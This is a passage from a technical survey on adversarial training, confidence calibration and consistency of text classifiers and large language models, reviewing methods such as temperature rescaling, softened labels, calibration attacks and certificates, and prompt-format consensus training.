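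The second claim has much stronger support. PGD narrowed the gap on attacked reviews by 5 points and ASCC by 2, entirely because the models made fewer mistakes. Their confidence on attacked reviews rose by about a point, when it should have fallen by about 60. Temperature scaling narrowed the gap by 10 points without retraining, but it did so by lowering confidence everywhere.

### Extreme confidence that looks like robustness

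Raina and colleagues began studying calibration because Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), a training method from image research, seemed to work too well. DDi finds several worst cases for each example and combines them into a single update. The DDi model kept 56.5% accuracy, compared with 17.8% for the ordinary model, under TextFooler, the synonym attack that Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* But the DDi model was also almost 100% confident in every prediction.

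The cause was gradient normalization, a step in the training code that scales every update to the same length. When Raina and colleagues removed it, the DDi model's average confidence on clean reviews dropped from 99.97% to 97.0%. When they added it to ordinary training, with no adversarial examples, confidence rose to 99.96%. This is probably because normalization enlarges the tiny gradient from a batch the model already classifies well, so training keeps raising confidence on examples the model already gets right.

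Next, they fitted a temperature to each model on clean validation reviews and attacked the rescaled models. The table shows accuracy in percent under TextFooler and DeepWordBug, which adds typos.

| Training | Clean confidence | TextFooler | TextFooler after rescaling | DeepWordBug | DeepWordBug after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.1 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 20.1 | 20.1 |
| PGD | 97.6 | 19.9 | 19.9 | 26.1 | 26.1 |
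| ASCC | 97.5 | 15.1 | 15.1 | 26.8 | 26.8 |
| FreeLB | – | 19.5 | 19.5 | 24.5 | 24.5 |
| Added DeepWordBug examples | – | 22.4 | 22.4 | 37.4 | 37.5 |
| Ordinary, normalized | 99.96 | 47.2 | 18.8 | 59.1 | 21.1 |
| DDi | 99.97 | 56.5 | 18.4 | 66.7 | 22.9 |
| PGD, normalized | 99.96 | 58.0 | 17.7 | 67.0 | 25.7 |

Nearly all the apparent robustness of the last three models disappeared. The methods without normalization kept their small but real gains, except for ASCC, which did slightly worse than ordinary training under TextFooler.

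Extreme confidence interferes with an attack's search for words to change. TextFooler chooses a word by deleting each one in turn and measuring how far the model's confidence falls. Suppose the correct label's logit is 3 above the other label's, deleting one word cuts this lead to 2, and deleting another cuts it to 2.9. Confidence drops from 0.953 to 0.881 in the first case and to 0.948 in the second, so the attack picks the first word. If the same model had logits 20 times as large, the leads would be 60, 40 and 58. A computer rounds all three probabilities to exactly 1, so the attack can't use them to rank the words. The model is no more robust, because the same edits still change its answer.

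Raina and colleagues confirmed this by ranking the words in each review by their importance to the attack, once for the ordinary model and once for a copy made extremely confident with a very low temperature. The two rankings should have been nearly the same, but their average correlation was only 0.29 for TextFooler. Extreme underconfidence also hides the differences between words. When average confidence was 50.00007%, accuracy under DeepWordBug appeared to rise from 20.1% to 32.2%.

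The effect also appeared with BERT and RoBERTa, and its size depended on the dataset. On AG News, which sorts articles into four topics, a very low temperature alone raised DeBERTa's apparent accuracy under TextFooler from 31.6% to 84.8%. On Twitter messages labelled with six emotions, the low temperature raised it from 5.8% to 16.6%.

### Rescaling before a robustness test

A developer comparing how well models withstand an attack should therefore rescale every model's confidence first. The developer fits a temperature to each model on clean validation examples, attacks the rescaled model, and tests the original model on the examples the attack finds. Rescaling gives the attack a usable signal, and it can't create artificial failures because it never changes the label a model chooses.

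Skipping rescaling is especially risky for anyone who wants calibrated confidence, because the three models that looked most robust in the table were also the most overconfident. Rescaling can also reverse the ranking of two models. A DDi model trained with three search steps per example appeared to keep 61.1% accuracy under PWWS, while one trained with seven steps appeared to keep only 40.1%. After rescaling, their accuracies were 23.1% and 31.2%, respectively.

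Fitting the temperature can fail when a model is extremely underconfident. For such a model, Raina and colleagues searched directly for the temperature at which DeepWordBug most reduced accuracy on validation reviews. Accuracy under attack was 22.0% with this temperature, compared with 31.5% with the fitted one. The search is much slower because it repeats the attack at each candidate temperature.

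Reusing adversarial examples made for a different model is not an adequate substitute for rescaling. TextFooler examples made for the ordinary model left the DDi model with 52.5% accuracy, compared with 18.4% when the attack used rescaling.

### Training at a high temperature

Raina and colleagues then looked for a change to training that would give real robustness. They divided the logits by a large temperature T in the training loss and removed the division at test time. With two labels and T = 200, the correct logit must exceed the other by about 590 to produce a probability of 0.95 in the training loss, so training pushes the logits much further apart than usual.

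They suggest that an attack then has to shift the logits further to change the label. That can't be the whole explanation, since multiplying all the logits by 200 would also multiply each word's effect by 200. They leave a full explanation to later work.

The next table shows accuracy in percent on Rotten Tomatoes, from T = 1 to T = 200, with every model rescaled before the attack. The BERT-based Adversarial Examples (BAE) attack uses BERT to suggest replacement words.

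| Test | Ordinary training | PGD | Added DeepWordBug examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 88.6 → 87.6 | 88.6 → 87.8 | 87.1 → 87.1 |
| BAE | 32.4 → 35.8 | 33.7 → 34.8 | 34.7 → 37.0 |
| TextFooler | 18.8 → 26.8 | 17.7 → 24.6 | 22.4 → 26.9 |
| PWWS | 21.4 → 31.5 | 25.2 → 31.5 | 26.1 → 31.4 |
| DeepWordBug | 21.1 → 35.2 | 25.7 → 31.8 | 37.4 → 36.4 |

A high temperature helped against every attack whose examples were not in the training data. Under attack, it hurt only when the model trained on DeepWordBug examples was attacked with DeepWordBug. Combining a high temperature with PGD was no better than using a high temperature alone, even though PGD's search takes a lot of compute. Results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points for ordinary training at T = 200 under TextFooler.

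The gains did not appear on every dataset. On MRPC, where the model judges whether two sentences mean the same, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 38.8% to 43.9% at T = 10 but fell to 31.9% at T = 50. On AG News, accuracy under the same attack fell from 29.5% to 23.5% at T = 20 with the full training set but rose from 32.3% to 38.3% with 10,000 training examples. The temperature therefore needs tuning for each dataset. Raina and colleagues found that the best temperature was similar for all four attacks, so a developer can tune it with one attack and expect some benefit against others.

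A model trained this way needs a fitted temperature before anyone uses its confidence, because its raw probabilities are close to 1. It also needs one before a robustness test, because without rescaling the T = 200 model seemed to keep 56.6% accuracy under TextFooler, about twice its true accuracy.

This casts doubt on the larger gains in the benchmark by Wang and Lin. On SST-2, another set of film reviews, they report that training at T = 10 raised DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 8.6% to 55.0%, while PGD and FreeLB reached only 8.7% and 10.3%. They do not mention rescaling before the attack, so some of the 46-point gain is probably illusory. They credit the method with softening overconfident predictions, but they did not measure calibration. A model trained at a high temperature also makes sharper predictions once the temperature is removed.

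Wang and Lin also propose a version whose temperature varies with the entropy H of each prediction, with T = 10 + 0.5 × H. With two labels, H can't exceed 0.69, so T stays between 10 and 10.35. That is nearly a fixed temperature, and the extra point of accuracy it gained on SST-2 may be noise.

Raina and colleagues did not report average confidence for the high-temperature models after rescaling. The method makes the model correct more often under attack, but nothing in the loss lowers its confidence on the reviews it still gets wrong.

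### Other measurements

Few other studies have measured calibration after adversarial training of text models. Hiremath and Hiremath report that PGD-style training in embedding space raised ECE slightly on each of three tasks (0.142 to 0.157, 0.109 to 0.128 and 0.088 to 0.103), while accuracy on perturbed inputs rose by 6 to 8 points. These results fit the small increase in the clean gap for PGD and ASCC, but they add little support because they come from the same unnamed models and datasets as the paper's other results. Hiremath and Hiremath also do not specify whether they measured ECE on clean or perturbed inputs.

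*FreeLB* (2019) contains indirect evidence about confidence near clean inputs. It measured how much the loss of a large RoBERTa model could rise when its embeddings moved slightly, using only examples that all the compared models classified correctly. On CoLA, a test of grammatical judgment, the typical worst increase was 0.0006 after ordinary training, 0.0001 after FreeLB and 0.013 after PGD. FreeLB made confidence steadier but not lower. The typical clean loss on these examples corresponds to a confidence of about 99.9% with both ordinary training and FreeLB. Such confidence is harmful only on wrong answers, which the test excluded.

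Adversarial training could still improve calibration on perturbed text if it raised accuracy enough. Under the PWWS attack, Dong and colleagues increased BERT's accuracy on IMDb film reviews from 40.7% to 68.3% with a basic version of their loss, and to 70.1% with an added term that preserves what the model learned in pretraining. They report only accuracy, but if average confidence had been 90% before and after training, the basic version would have cut overconfidence from 49 points to 22. Little of this benefit remains on Rotten Tomatoes, where accuracy rises by only a few points.

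Results on image models are more favourable. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) found that adversarial training lowered ECE on corrupted photographs from 16.6% to 10.5%. With a temperature fitted to each network, ECE was 11.3% after ordinary training and 5.8% after adversarial training, so a general drop in confidence does not explain all of the improvement. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) reported that, among 23 published image models, the adversarially trained ones also resisted attacks on their calibration. However, *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) found that an adversarially trained model that resisted standard attacks did worse when the attack targeted the entropy of its predictions.

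The benefit for images may not carry over to text. Blur and noise change pixel values, as the training perturbations do, but a typo or synonym replaces whole tokens and can move their embeddings much further than PGD does. Ordinary and adversarially trained text models still need to be compared on random typos and paraphrases, with a temperature fitted separately to each model.

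## Adding a calibration objective to adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training pushes a model towards full confidence in the correct label on every perturbed input, even the kinds it usually gets wrong. A developer can change this by softening the labels, penalizing the gap between confidence and accuracy, or searching for perturbations that damage calibration instead of accuracy. Researchers developed these methods almost entirely on image classifiers, and only one of the training methods below has results on text.

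### Softer labels for inputs pushed further

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, lowered the target probability as the perturbation grew. Half of each training batch is clean. For each image in the other half, the method searches for the change δ, up to a size limit ε, that gives some wrong label the highest confidence. The target for label k on the perturbed image is

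q_k = λ × (1 if k is the correct label, otherwise 0) + (1 − λ) / K

λ = (1 − min(1, |δ| / ε))^ρ

where K is the number of labels, |δ| is the largest change to any pixel, and ρ was 10. The loss is cross-entropy with these softened targets. With two labels, the target for the correct one drops quickly:

| Size of the change, as a share of the limit | Target for the correct label |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 |
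| 5% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.67 |
| 20% | 0.55 |
| 50% or more | 0.50 |

A network trained this way should also have low confidence on inputs with larger or different kinds of changes, so that software can reject them. Stutz and colleagues tested only on images, and set the rejection threshold so that 99% of correctly classified clean images passed. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the table gives the percentage of errors among the images that passed.

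| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Softened targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 7.4 | 15.5 | 6.7 |
| Attacked as in training | 100.0 | 62.7 | 68.4 |
| Same attack, twice the size limit | 100.0 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| Attack limited by the total size of the change | 100.0 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| Attack limited to a few pixels | 84.7 | 74.4 | 23.0 |
| Blur, noise and other corruptions | 12.3 | 16.2 | 8.5 |

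Softened targets did slightly worse than adversarial training on the attack used in training but much better on two kinds of attack not used in training. They also reduced accuracy on clean images far less. Part of the reason may be that adversarial training gives the same input conflicting labels when an allowed change turns one real input into another with a different label. For example, if an attack is allowed to replace "riveting" with "baffling", ordinary adversarial training pushes the model towards full confidence in both labels for the same review. Stutz and colleagues proved that softened targets avoid the resulting errors in a simple case with two such inputs.

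The target confidence depends on the size of the change, not on how often the model is right, so this isn't calibration in the usual sense, despite the paper's title. Suppose a change of 10% of the limit leaves enough information to identify the label 90% of the time. With the targets above, the loss is lowest at a confidence of 0.9 × 0.67 + 0.1 × 0.33 = 0.64, which is 26 points below the calibrated value of 0.9.

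Calibration on clean images did not consistently improve either. In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured an ECE of 2.37% with this method on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.49% after ordinary training. On CIFAR-100, the method raised ECE from 6.11% to 7.95%.

### Answers lost to rejection

Rejecting perturbed inputs protects users from confident mistakes, but it also discards correct answers. The error rates above leave out rejected images, so a method can lower its error rate by rejecting more. Suppose one network accepts 98 of 100 corrupted photographs and gets 12 of them wrong, and another accepts 60 and gets 5 wrong. The second has the lower error rate (8.3% against 12.2%) but gives 55 correct answers instead of 86.

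The loss matters more for typos than for deliberate attacks, because most misspelled messages come from ordinary users who want an answer. Suppose 70 of 100 misspelled reviews are readable and 30 are garbled, and a model classifies 90% of the readable ones correctly and guesses on the garbled ones. If training has made it report 55% confidence on all misspelled text, a 60% threshold sends all 100 reviews to a person. A calibrated model would report 90% on the readable reviews and 50% on the garbled ones, so the same threshold would accept 63 right answers and 7 wrong ones. Sending every review to a person would be better only if a wrong answer did more than nine times as much harm as a right one did good.

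Developers should therefore report the error rate together with the share of perturbed inputs the model accepts and the share it rejects but would have answered correctly.

### Softer labels for easily attacked examples

Qin and colleagues used attacks to decide which clean examples needed softer labels, but did not train on the attacked images. They first measured the smallest change to each image that altered an ordinary network's prediction. The network tended to be most overconfident on images that needed only a small change, although this pattern was weaker on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

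Their method sorts the training images into ten equal groups by the size of that change, and does the same with a validation set. Each group starts with ordinary labels. After every pass through the data, the method updates the target for the correct label in each group:

new target = old target − α × (confidence − accuracy)

Confidence and accuracy are the averages for the matching validation group, and α controls how quickly the target changes. The method divides the remaining probability evenly among the labels, as in label smoothing. Suppose α is 0.1 and the most easily attacked group has 90% confidence but 70% accuracy. Its target falls from 1 to 0.98. If the gap then shrinks to 15 points, the next update lowers the target to 0.965. A group with 99% confidence and 99% accuracy keeps its target of 1.

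The next table gives ECE in percent. "Corrupted" means images with blur, noise, simulated weather and similar damage, none of it used in training.

| Method | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 6.1 | 18.2 | 16.7 | 10.7 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.3 | 14.0 | – | – |
| Label smoothing | 2.8 | 16.3 | 10.1 | 8.1 |
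| Softening by group, one attack before training | 2.6 | 14.2 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Softening by group, repeated attacks during training | 2.3 | 13.2 | – | – |

On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Qin and colleagues got an ECE of 6.4% with multiple groups and 9.6% with the same updates applied to a single group. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, however, temperature scaling did about as well as the version with one attack before training, and only slightly worse than the version that repeated the attacks. Accuracy on those images was about 52% with every method, so the differences in ECE came from confidence. On corrupted ImageNet images, averaging five ordinary networks gave a lower ECE (4.2%) than a single network with softened labels (6.9%).

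This design is the easiest of the image methods to adapt to text, because the training inputs stay clean. A developer could rank reviews by how many typos or synonym swaps it takes to change the predicted label. The ranking is useful only if reviews whose labels change easily are more overconfident than the rest, which a developer can check on validation data before retraining. Brom found that confidence on clean text did not predict how many typos it took to change a decision. This check is worth doing because that finding does not show whether the fragile decisions were also wrong more often.

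### Penalizing the gap directly

Tomani and Buettner (2020), in *Towards Trustworthy Predictions from Deep Neural Networks with Fast Adversarial Calibration*, added a measure of calibration error to the loss. For each batch, their method picks a perturbation size at random and takes one gradient step of that size to raise the loss on every example. It sorts the network's answers on the perturbed batch into ten confidence bins and computes

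gap = √( Σ_i (accuracy of the bin containing i − confidence_i)² )

Suppose a batch has ten perturbed reviews, and the model gives each answer 95% confidence but gets only seven right. Each answer adds (0.95 − 0.70)² = 0.0625 to the sum, so the gap is √0.625 ≈ 0.79. The gap is zero when the model reports 70% on all ten. The penalty therefore trains the model's confidence to track its actual accuracy on inputs perturbed to that degree. Using the same perturbation size throughout a batch also prevents underconfidence on light perturbations from cancelling overconfidence on heavy ones.

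The full loss is the sum of the ordinary loss on clean examples, this gap, and a term that spreads probability evenly over the wrong labels. Combined with the ordinary loss, the last term is a form of label smoothing, because it rewards a small probability for every wrong label on every example. Tomani and Buettner present it more narrowly, as a way to make the network less certain when it cannot identify the correct label. The network never trains on the correct labels of the perturbed examples, so the method does little to improve its accuracy on them.

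On nine kinds of perturbation not used in training, average ECE fell from 0.243 to 0.082 for handwritten digits and from 0.329 to 0.127 for CIFAR-10. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 87.2% to 86.6%. The best existing method in the comparison came close on CIFAR-10, with an ECE of 0.137. Tomani and Buettner also tested sequence data, using perturbations that included word swaps, and report that their method had a substantial advantage. They left temperature scaling out of the main comparison because Ovadia and colleagues had already found it weak under changed inputs.

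Small batches can leave a bin with only one answer. The bin's accuracy is then 0 or 1, so the penalty pushes that answer's confidence towards an extreme. Replacing bin accuracy with the 0-or-1 outcome for each answer would turn the sum into the Brier score, which needs no bins.

### Training on attacks against calibration

An attack can also change a model's confidence without changing its answers. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) studies a version that lowers confidence in right answers and raises it in wrong ones. For a classifier with accuracy q and K labels, this attack can raise ECE to as much as 1 − q/K. With two labels and 90% accuracy, the limit is 0.55, reached when the classifier has 50% confidence in its right answers and 100% in its wrong ones.

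Their first defence trains the network on such attacks, with the loss

−log p_y(x′)

where x′ is the image after an attack that raises or lowers confidence but keeps the predicted label. Suppose the model correctly calls an input positive with 90% confidence, and the attack lowers this to 52%. The gradient on the positive logit grows from −0.10 to −0.48, so training pushes the confidence back up. If the model wrongly calls a positive input negative, training pushes it towards "positive". The loss still has full confidence in the correct label as its goal, and no term compares confidence with accuracy.

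The second defence, compression scaling, needs no retraining. It moves low confidences into a narrower, higher range. If it maps the range from 40% to 60% onto 85% to 90%, a confidence of 50% becomes 87.5%.

The table shows ECE after the attack for two image networks, ResNet-50 and Vision Transformer (ViT), on CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 object photographs, and German traffic signs.

| Defence | ResNet, CIFAR-100 | ResNet, Caltech-101 | ResNet, traffic signs | ViT, CIFAR-100 | ViT, Caltech-101 |
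|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.643 | 0.347 | 0.396 | 0.568 | 0.313 |
| Adversarial training | 0.431 | 0.079 | 0.160 | 0.519 | 0.229 |
| Training on calibration attacks | 0.504 | 0.264 | 0.324 | 0.537 | 0.316 |
| Compression scaling | 0.218 | 0.065 | 0.097 | 0.137 | 0.068 |

Training on calibration attacks gave less protection against those attacks than ordinary adversarial training did, but it usually preserved more accuracy (84.2% versus 79.0% for ResNet on CIFAR-100). One likely explanation for both results is that calibration attacks produce milder training examples, because each attack has to stop before the predicted label changes.

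Compression scaling did best in this table because the attack left accuracy unchanged and the networks were right on about 88% to 97% of images, so raising low confidences was nearly always the right correction. On misspelled text, compression scaling could make calibration much worse. If typos cut accuracy to 60% and confidence to 70%, raising that confidence to 90% would widen the gap from 10 points to 30.

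Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, raised the ECE of an ImageNet network from 3.7% to 47.2% with tiny pixel changes that left every prediction the same. The most damaging attack of the same size on an adversarially trained network raised ECE only to 13.5%, although that network's ECE was already 9.0% before the attack.

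Their training method, adversarial calibration training, finds the changes γ that maximize a calibration loss over a group of examples, then minimizes the ordinary loss on the changed examples:

minimize −log p_y(x + γ*), where γ* maximizes the calibration loss

One version of the attack maximizes the Brier score and the other maximizes an approximation of ECE, which can lead to different changes in confidence. Suppose one answer is right, another is wrong, and an attack can move each confidence anywhere between 0.6 and 0.8. The Brier score is highest with the right answer at 0.6 and the wrong one at 0.8. If both fall in one wide bin, average confidence is then 0.7 and accuracy is 0.5, so ECE is 0.2. Moving both answers to 0.8 raises ECE to 0.3. An attack on ECE therefore has to consider answers together.

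### What a calibration certificate guarantees

Attacks can show that a model's calibration fails, but they can't prove that it is safe. A certificate is a proven limit on how bad calibration can get under any change up to a given size. Emde and colleagues built theirs on randomized smoothing, which runs a network on many copies of an image with random noise added and combines the outputs. Existing mathematical results then guarantee that, within a distance R of each image, the predicted label stays the same and confidence stays between a lower limit l and an upper limit u.

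The worst possible Brier score follows directly. Every right answer takes its lowest confidence and every wrong answer its highest:

worst Brier score = (1/N) × [ Σ over right answers (1 − l)² + Σ over wrong answers u² ]

Suppose a model gives three right answers and one wrong one, each with confidence 0.85 that is guaranteed to stay between 0.70 and 0.95 under perturbation. The Brier score is 0.20 without perturbation and at most 0.29 with it. The maximum ECE is harder to compute because answers can move between bins. Emde and colleagues searched for it numerically, so the true maximum could be higher than their estimate.

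The distance R is the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. If color values run from 0 to 1, R = 1 allows a change of about 0.018 to each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, or a much larger change to a few of them. For each distance, the table gives the estimated worst ECE on CIFAR-10, in percent, for the best-calibrated networks among those with close to the highest guaranteed accuracy.

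| Training | R = 0.05 | R = 0.2 | R = 0.5 | R = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 10.9 | 27.8 | 49.3 | 56.4 |
| Further training on Brier attacks | 10.0 | 27.1 | 41.3 | 52.1 |
| Further training on ECE attacks | 10.1 | 27.2 | 42.2 | 47.1 |

The training clearly helped at the two larger distances, but a worst-case ECE of 47% still leaves the confidence unreliable. The calibration figures also cover only images whose label the method could guarantee. At R = 1, guaranteed accuracy was only 35% to 38%. On ImageNet, the training changed the results by just 1 to 2%. Emde and colleagues, like Obadinma and colleagues, tested only images.

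### Why the certificates do not carry over to words

One could add the same noise to a language model's embeddings, but the resulting guarantee would be of little use against typos or synonyms. Suppose the embeddings of "film" and "movie" are 0.8 apart and the certificate covers a radius of 0.25. It then includes many points that match no word but excludes "movie", a swap a user might make. Extending the radius to 0.8 would include "movie", but it might also include words that change the answer, since opposites such as "good" and "bad" appear in similar sentences and can have similar embeddings. Changing four words by 0.8 each moves the whole input by 1.6, so edits to more words need a larger radius.

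Small shifts of the original embeddings represent typos even less well, because a typo can split a word into several tokens and change the length of the input, which no such shift can do.

A useful certificate for text would cover a defined set of edits, such as replacing up to three words with synonyms from a fixed list. The formula for the worst Brier score would still apply if we could prove that the label stays the same and find the lowest and highest confidence over all those edits. The amount of computation is another obstacle, since Emde and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image in their main certification tests.

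### Transfer to language models

A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no version of these training methods for large language models, so their transfer from images to such models appears to be untested. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) shows the need for them. On film reviews from *Adversarial GLUE*, attacks that lowered accuracy reduced average verbal confidence by at most 5%. Attacks aimed at confidence itself lowered it more, but still often changed answers without a matching drop in confidence. One such attack, which used synonyms and typos, changed 25% of GPT-4o's originally correct answers but lowered its average confidence by only 6.6 points. Obadinma and Zhu found common defences largely ineffective or counterproductive.

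The closest text version of these methods would search for the typo or synonym that most increases the squared gap between confidence and correctness. It would then train confidence on the edited input towards 1 if the model's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. However, this could improve calibration on attacks while worsening it on the mistakes ordinary users make. Suppose accuracy is 20% on typos an attacker chose and 80% on random ones, and the model cannot tell them apart. Training on equal numbers of each leads to 50% confidence on both, which is 30 points too low for the random typos. The training mixture should match the inputs the deployed model will receive, as it should when fitting a temperature.

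## Training large language models for steady confidence across paraphrases and prompt formats

A training loss can compare a classifier's outputs on two versions of an input label by label. This is harder with large language models, which usually answer in free text and often state their confidence in that text. Suppose a model answers one wording of a question with "Mary Shelley, 90%" and another with "The author was Mary Shelley, 70%". Most of the tokens differ, but only the change from 90% to 70% matters for calibration. To train for steady confidence, a developer has to match answers by meaning and decide which number the model should state.

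People word the same question in many ways. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model's confidence should depend on the meaning of the question and its answer, so two equivalent wordings should produce the same confidence in the same answer.

### Setting a target for a group of wordings

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Write several wordings of each training question and check that they have the same correct answer.
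2. Have the model answer each wording and state its confidence, then group the answers by meaning.
3. Mark the answers and set one confidence target for the whole group of wordings.
4. Fine-tune the model to state that target after its answer to each wording.
5. Collect new answers from the trained model, because its accuracy will have changed, and either set new targets or recalibrate.

Another language model can do the grouping in the second step, as GPT-4.1 did for trivia questions in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*. The request for confidence should also vary during training. Xia and colleagues found that larger models were steadier when this request changed, so smaller models probably need the variety more.

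The choice of target in the third step matters most. Suppose a model answers five wordings of one question and gets three right:

| Wording | Answer | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the novel Frankenstein? | Mary Shelley | 95% |
| Who is the author of Frankenstein? | Mary Shelley | 90% |
| Frankenstein is a novel by which writer? | Lord Byron | 85% |
| Which writer created Frankenstein? | Mary Shelley | 70% |
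| Frankenstein came from whose pen? | Percy Shelley | 60% |

The next table compares possible targets. The Brier score is what the model would get if it kept these answers and its stated confidence matched each target exactly.

| Target | On the three right answers | On the two wrong answers | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (confidence before training) | 95%, 90%, 70% | 85%, 60% | 0.237 |
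| Average confidence | 80% | 80% | 0.280 |
| Group accuracy | 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| Correctness on each wording | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Share of wordings with the same answer | 60% | 20% | 0.112 |

Average confidence is the worst training target because it makes the model's confidence steady but leaves it 20 points too high. It can also push a model towards one answer. When Pinneri and Louizos trained their guard models towards the average score, some no longer rated any paraphrase as confidently unsafe.

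Group accuracy removes the overconfidence, but it has the model state 60% for both Mary Shelley and Lord Byron, who can't each have a 60% chance of being the author. It also discards useful information. Before training, the right answer had the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, which is why the original Brier score was slightly better. Group accuracy makes the most sense when the model states its confidence before it answers, because there is no particular answer to judge.

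Correctness on each wording is a better target for confidence in a specific answer than group accuracy, the share of a question's paraphrases that the model answers correctly. A Brier score of zero is unrealistic, since a model could reach it only by memorizing which answers were wrong. On new questions, a model that can't tell good wordings from bad ones should learn to state the group accuracy. If it can tell that an unusual phrase leads to more mistakes, it can lower its confidence for wordings that use it. But targets of 0% and 100% are noisy, so training on them takes more questions than training on group accuracy.

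The share of wordings that produce the same answer can be computed without an answer key, but it measures agreement, not correctness. If three of the five wordings had produced "Lord Byron", the target for that answer would have been 60%. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* used a similar target, the share of repeated samples that matched the most common answer to one prompt. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that a preregistered attempt to teach Gemma 3 4B to state such a share failed, but that a later change to the method made it work.

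### Majority votes across prompt formats

The most thorough study of training across prompt formats is *Flip-Flop Consistency*, by researchers at the University of Southern California. Their method uses no answer key. It shows the model each question in several prompt formats and treats the answer chosen in more than half of them as the correct label. If no answer has a majority, it skips the question.

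The main part of the loss trains the model to give the majority answer in every format:

consensus loss = λ × (1/V) × Σ_v −log p_v(majority answer)

Here p_v is the probability of that answer in format v. Further terms bring the formats closer together. For each format that voted with the majority, the method calculates a margin, the log-probability of the majority answer minus that of the best alternative. If all formats agree and their median margin is large enough, it adds a Jensen–Shannon penalty on the differences among them. Otherwise it puts the majority formats with the largest margins into a confident set T and the rest into a set S, and adds two penalties:

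- a Jensen–Shannon penalty on differences within T
- w × the average of KL(q_s, q_T) over the formats s in S

where q_s is the model's output in format s and q_T is the average output in T. The weight w grows with the difference between the two sets in the average log-probability of the majority answer, so the pull is strongest when S lags far behind.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 11 datasets, each with 4 to 15 prompt formats. The tasks included judging whether one sentence follows from another and choosing the best ending to a story. They measured agreement as the chance that two formats picked at random give the same answer:

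agreement = Σ_c n_c (n_c − 1) / (V (V − 1))

where n_c is the number of formats that chose answer c. For the five answers about *Frankenstein*, it is (3 × 2) / (5 × 4) = 0.30. The table gives averages over the datasets, in percent for agreement and in points for F1.

| Training | Agreement | Mean F1 | Standard deviation of F1 across formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9 | 47.5 | 10.0 |
| Pairwise consistency loss of Zhou and colleagues | 66.5 | 48.9 | 9.6 |
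| Consensus loss alone | 78.5 | 55.9 | 7.0 |
| Full method | 78.5 | 56.5 | 6.7 |

The full method raised agreement by 11.62 percentage points and F1 by 8.94. Nearly all of this improvement came from the consensus loss, which is far simpler than the other terms. Those terms added about half a point of F1 and nothing to agreement. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, agreement rose by 14.21 points and F1 by 7.98.

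The method works best when the majority answer is usually right. On HellaSwag, F1 rose from 35.4 to 70.3. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, agreement among the model's answers rose from 85.0% to 87.0%, but F1 fell from 11.5 to 10.0.

The researchers also tested formats left out of training. For three datasets with 15 formats each, they trained on the first 5 or 10 and tested on the last 5. For a fourth dataset, RTE, they trained on 5 formats and tested on the other 5. Training improved F1 and agreement on the unused formats and reduced the variation between them. More training formats generally helped, though one dataset did slightly worse with 10. The models trained on the largest number of formats had also trained on the test formats, so their results are not evidence of transfer. All the formats came from one public collection of prompt templates,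 and the study did not include typos or other heavy noise.

The researchers did not evaluate calibration, and a model can give consistent answers across formats without being calibrated. Suppose the model's majority answer is right on 70 of 100 questions. The consensus loss is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of 1 in every format. Agreement is then perfect, but the model has 100% confidence and 70% accuracy. The loss is a proper scoring rule, but its target is the model's own majority vote instead of the correct answer. The divergence terms don't correct this because they don't penalize a mistake that all the formats share.

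Majority labels were often wrong. Before training, 93.9% of the validation questions had a majority label, but the F1 of those labels was only 59.5. A developer who uses this method should fit a temperature on labelled questions afterwards and check ECE separately for each format.

### Checking an answer against a paraphrase

Another approach trains the model to reword the question. In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) took multiple-choice questions from four existing datasets and had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each paraphrase them. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then answered each of the three wordings with the options in eight different orders. Choi kept a question only if the model got all eight orders right for only one or two of the three wordings. The paper calls this "inconsistent confidence", although Choi measured whether the answers were correct, not how confident the model was.

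Choi then fine-tuned three small models to restate the question, check that the same option is correct under both wordings, and answer. The paper's consistency score, XParaCon, is

XParaCon = −log₂(average standard deviation of accuracy across the three wordings)

so a one-point increase means half as much variation. The table converts the scores back into standard deviations, and all its figures are percentages or percentage points.

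| Model | General knowledge: accuracy | General knowledge: variation | Maths: accuracy | Maths: variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1 → 79.8 | 22 → 16 | 73.8 → 68.5 | 26 → 20 |
| Mistral-7B | 69.7 → 73.5 | 16 → 14 | 34.4 → 40.5 | 15 → 16 |
| Qwen3-4B | 80.2 → 82.1 | 14 → 13 | 94.2 → 95.1 | 4.5 → 3.5 |

Variation fell in five of the six cases. It fell most for Llama, but those results are the least reliable because Choi had selected the questions on which Llama was inconsistent. Almost any change to the model would probably make it look more consistent on them. Choi did not use Mistral or Qwen to select the questions, and their variation changed by only 1 or 2 points.

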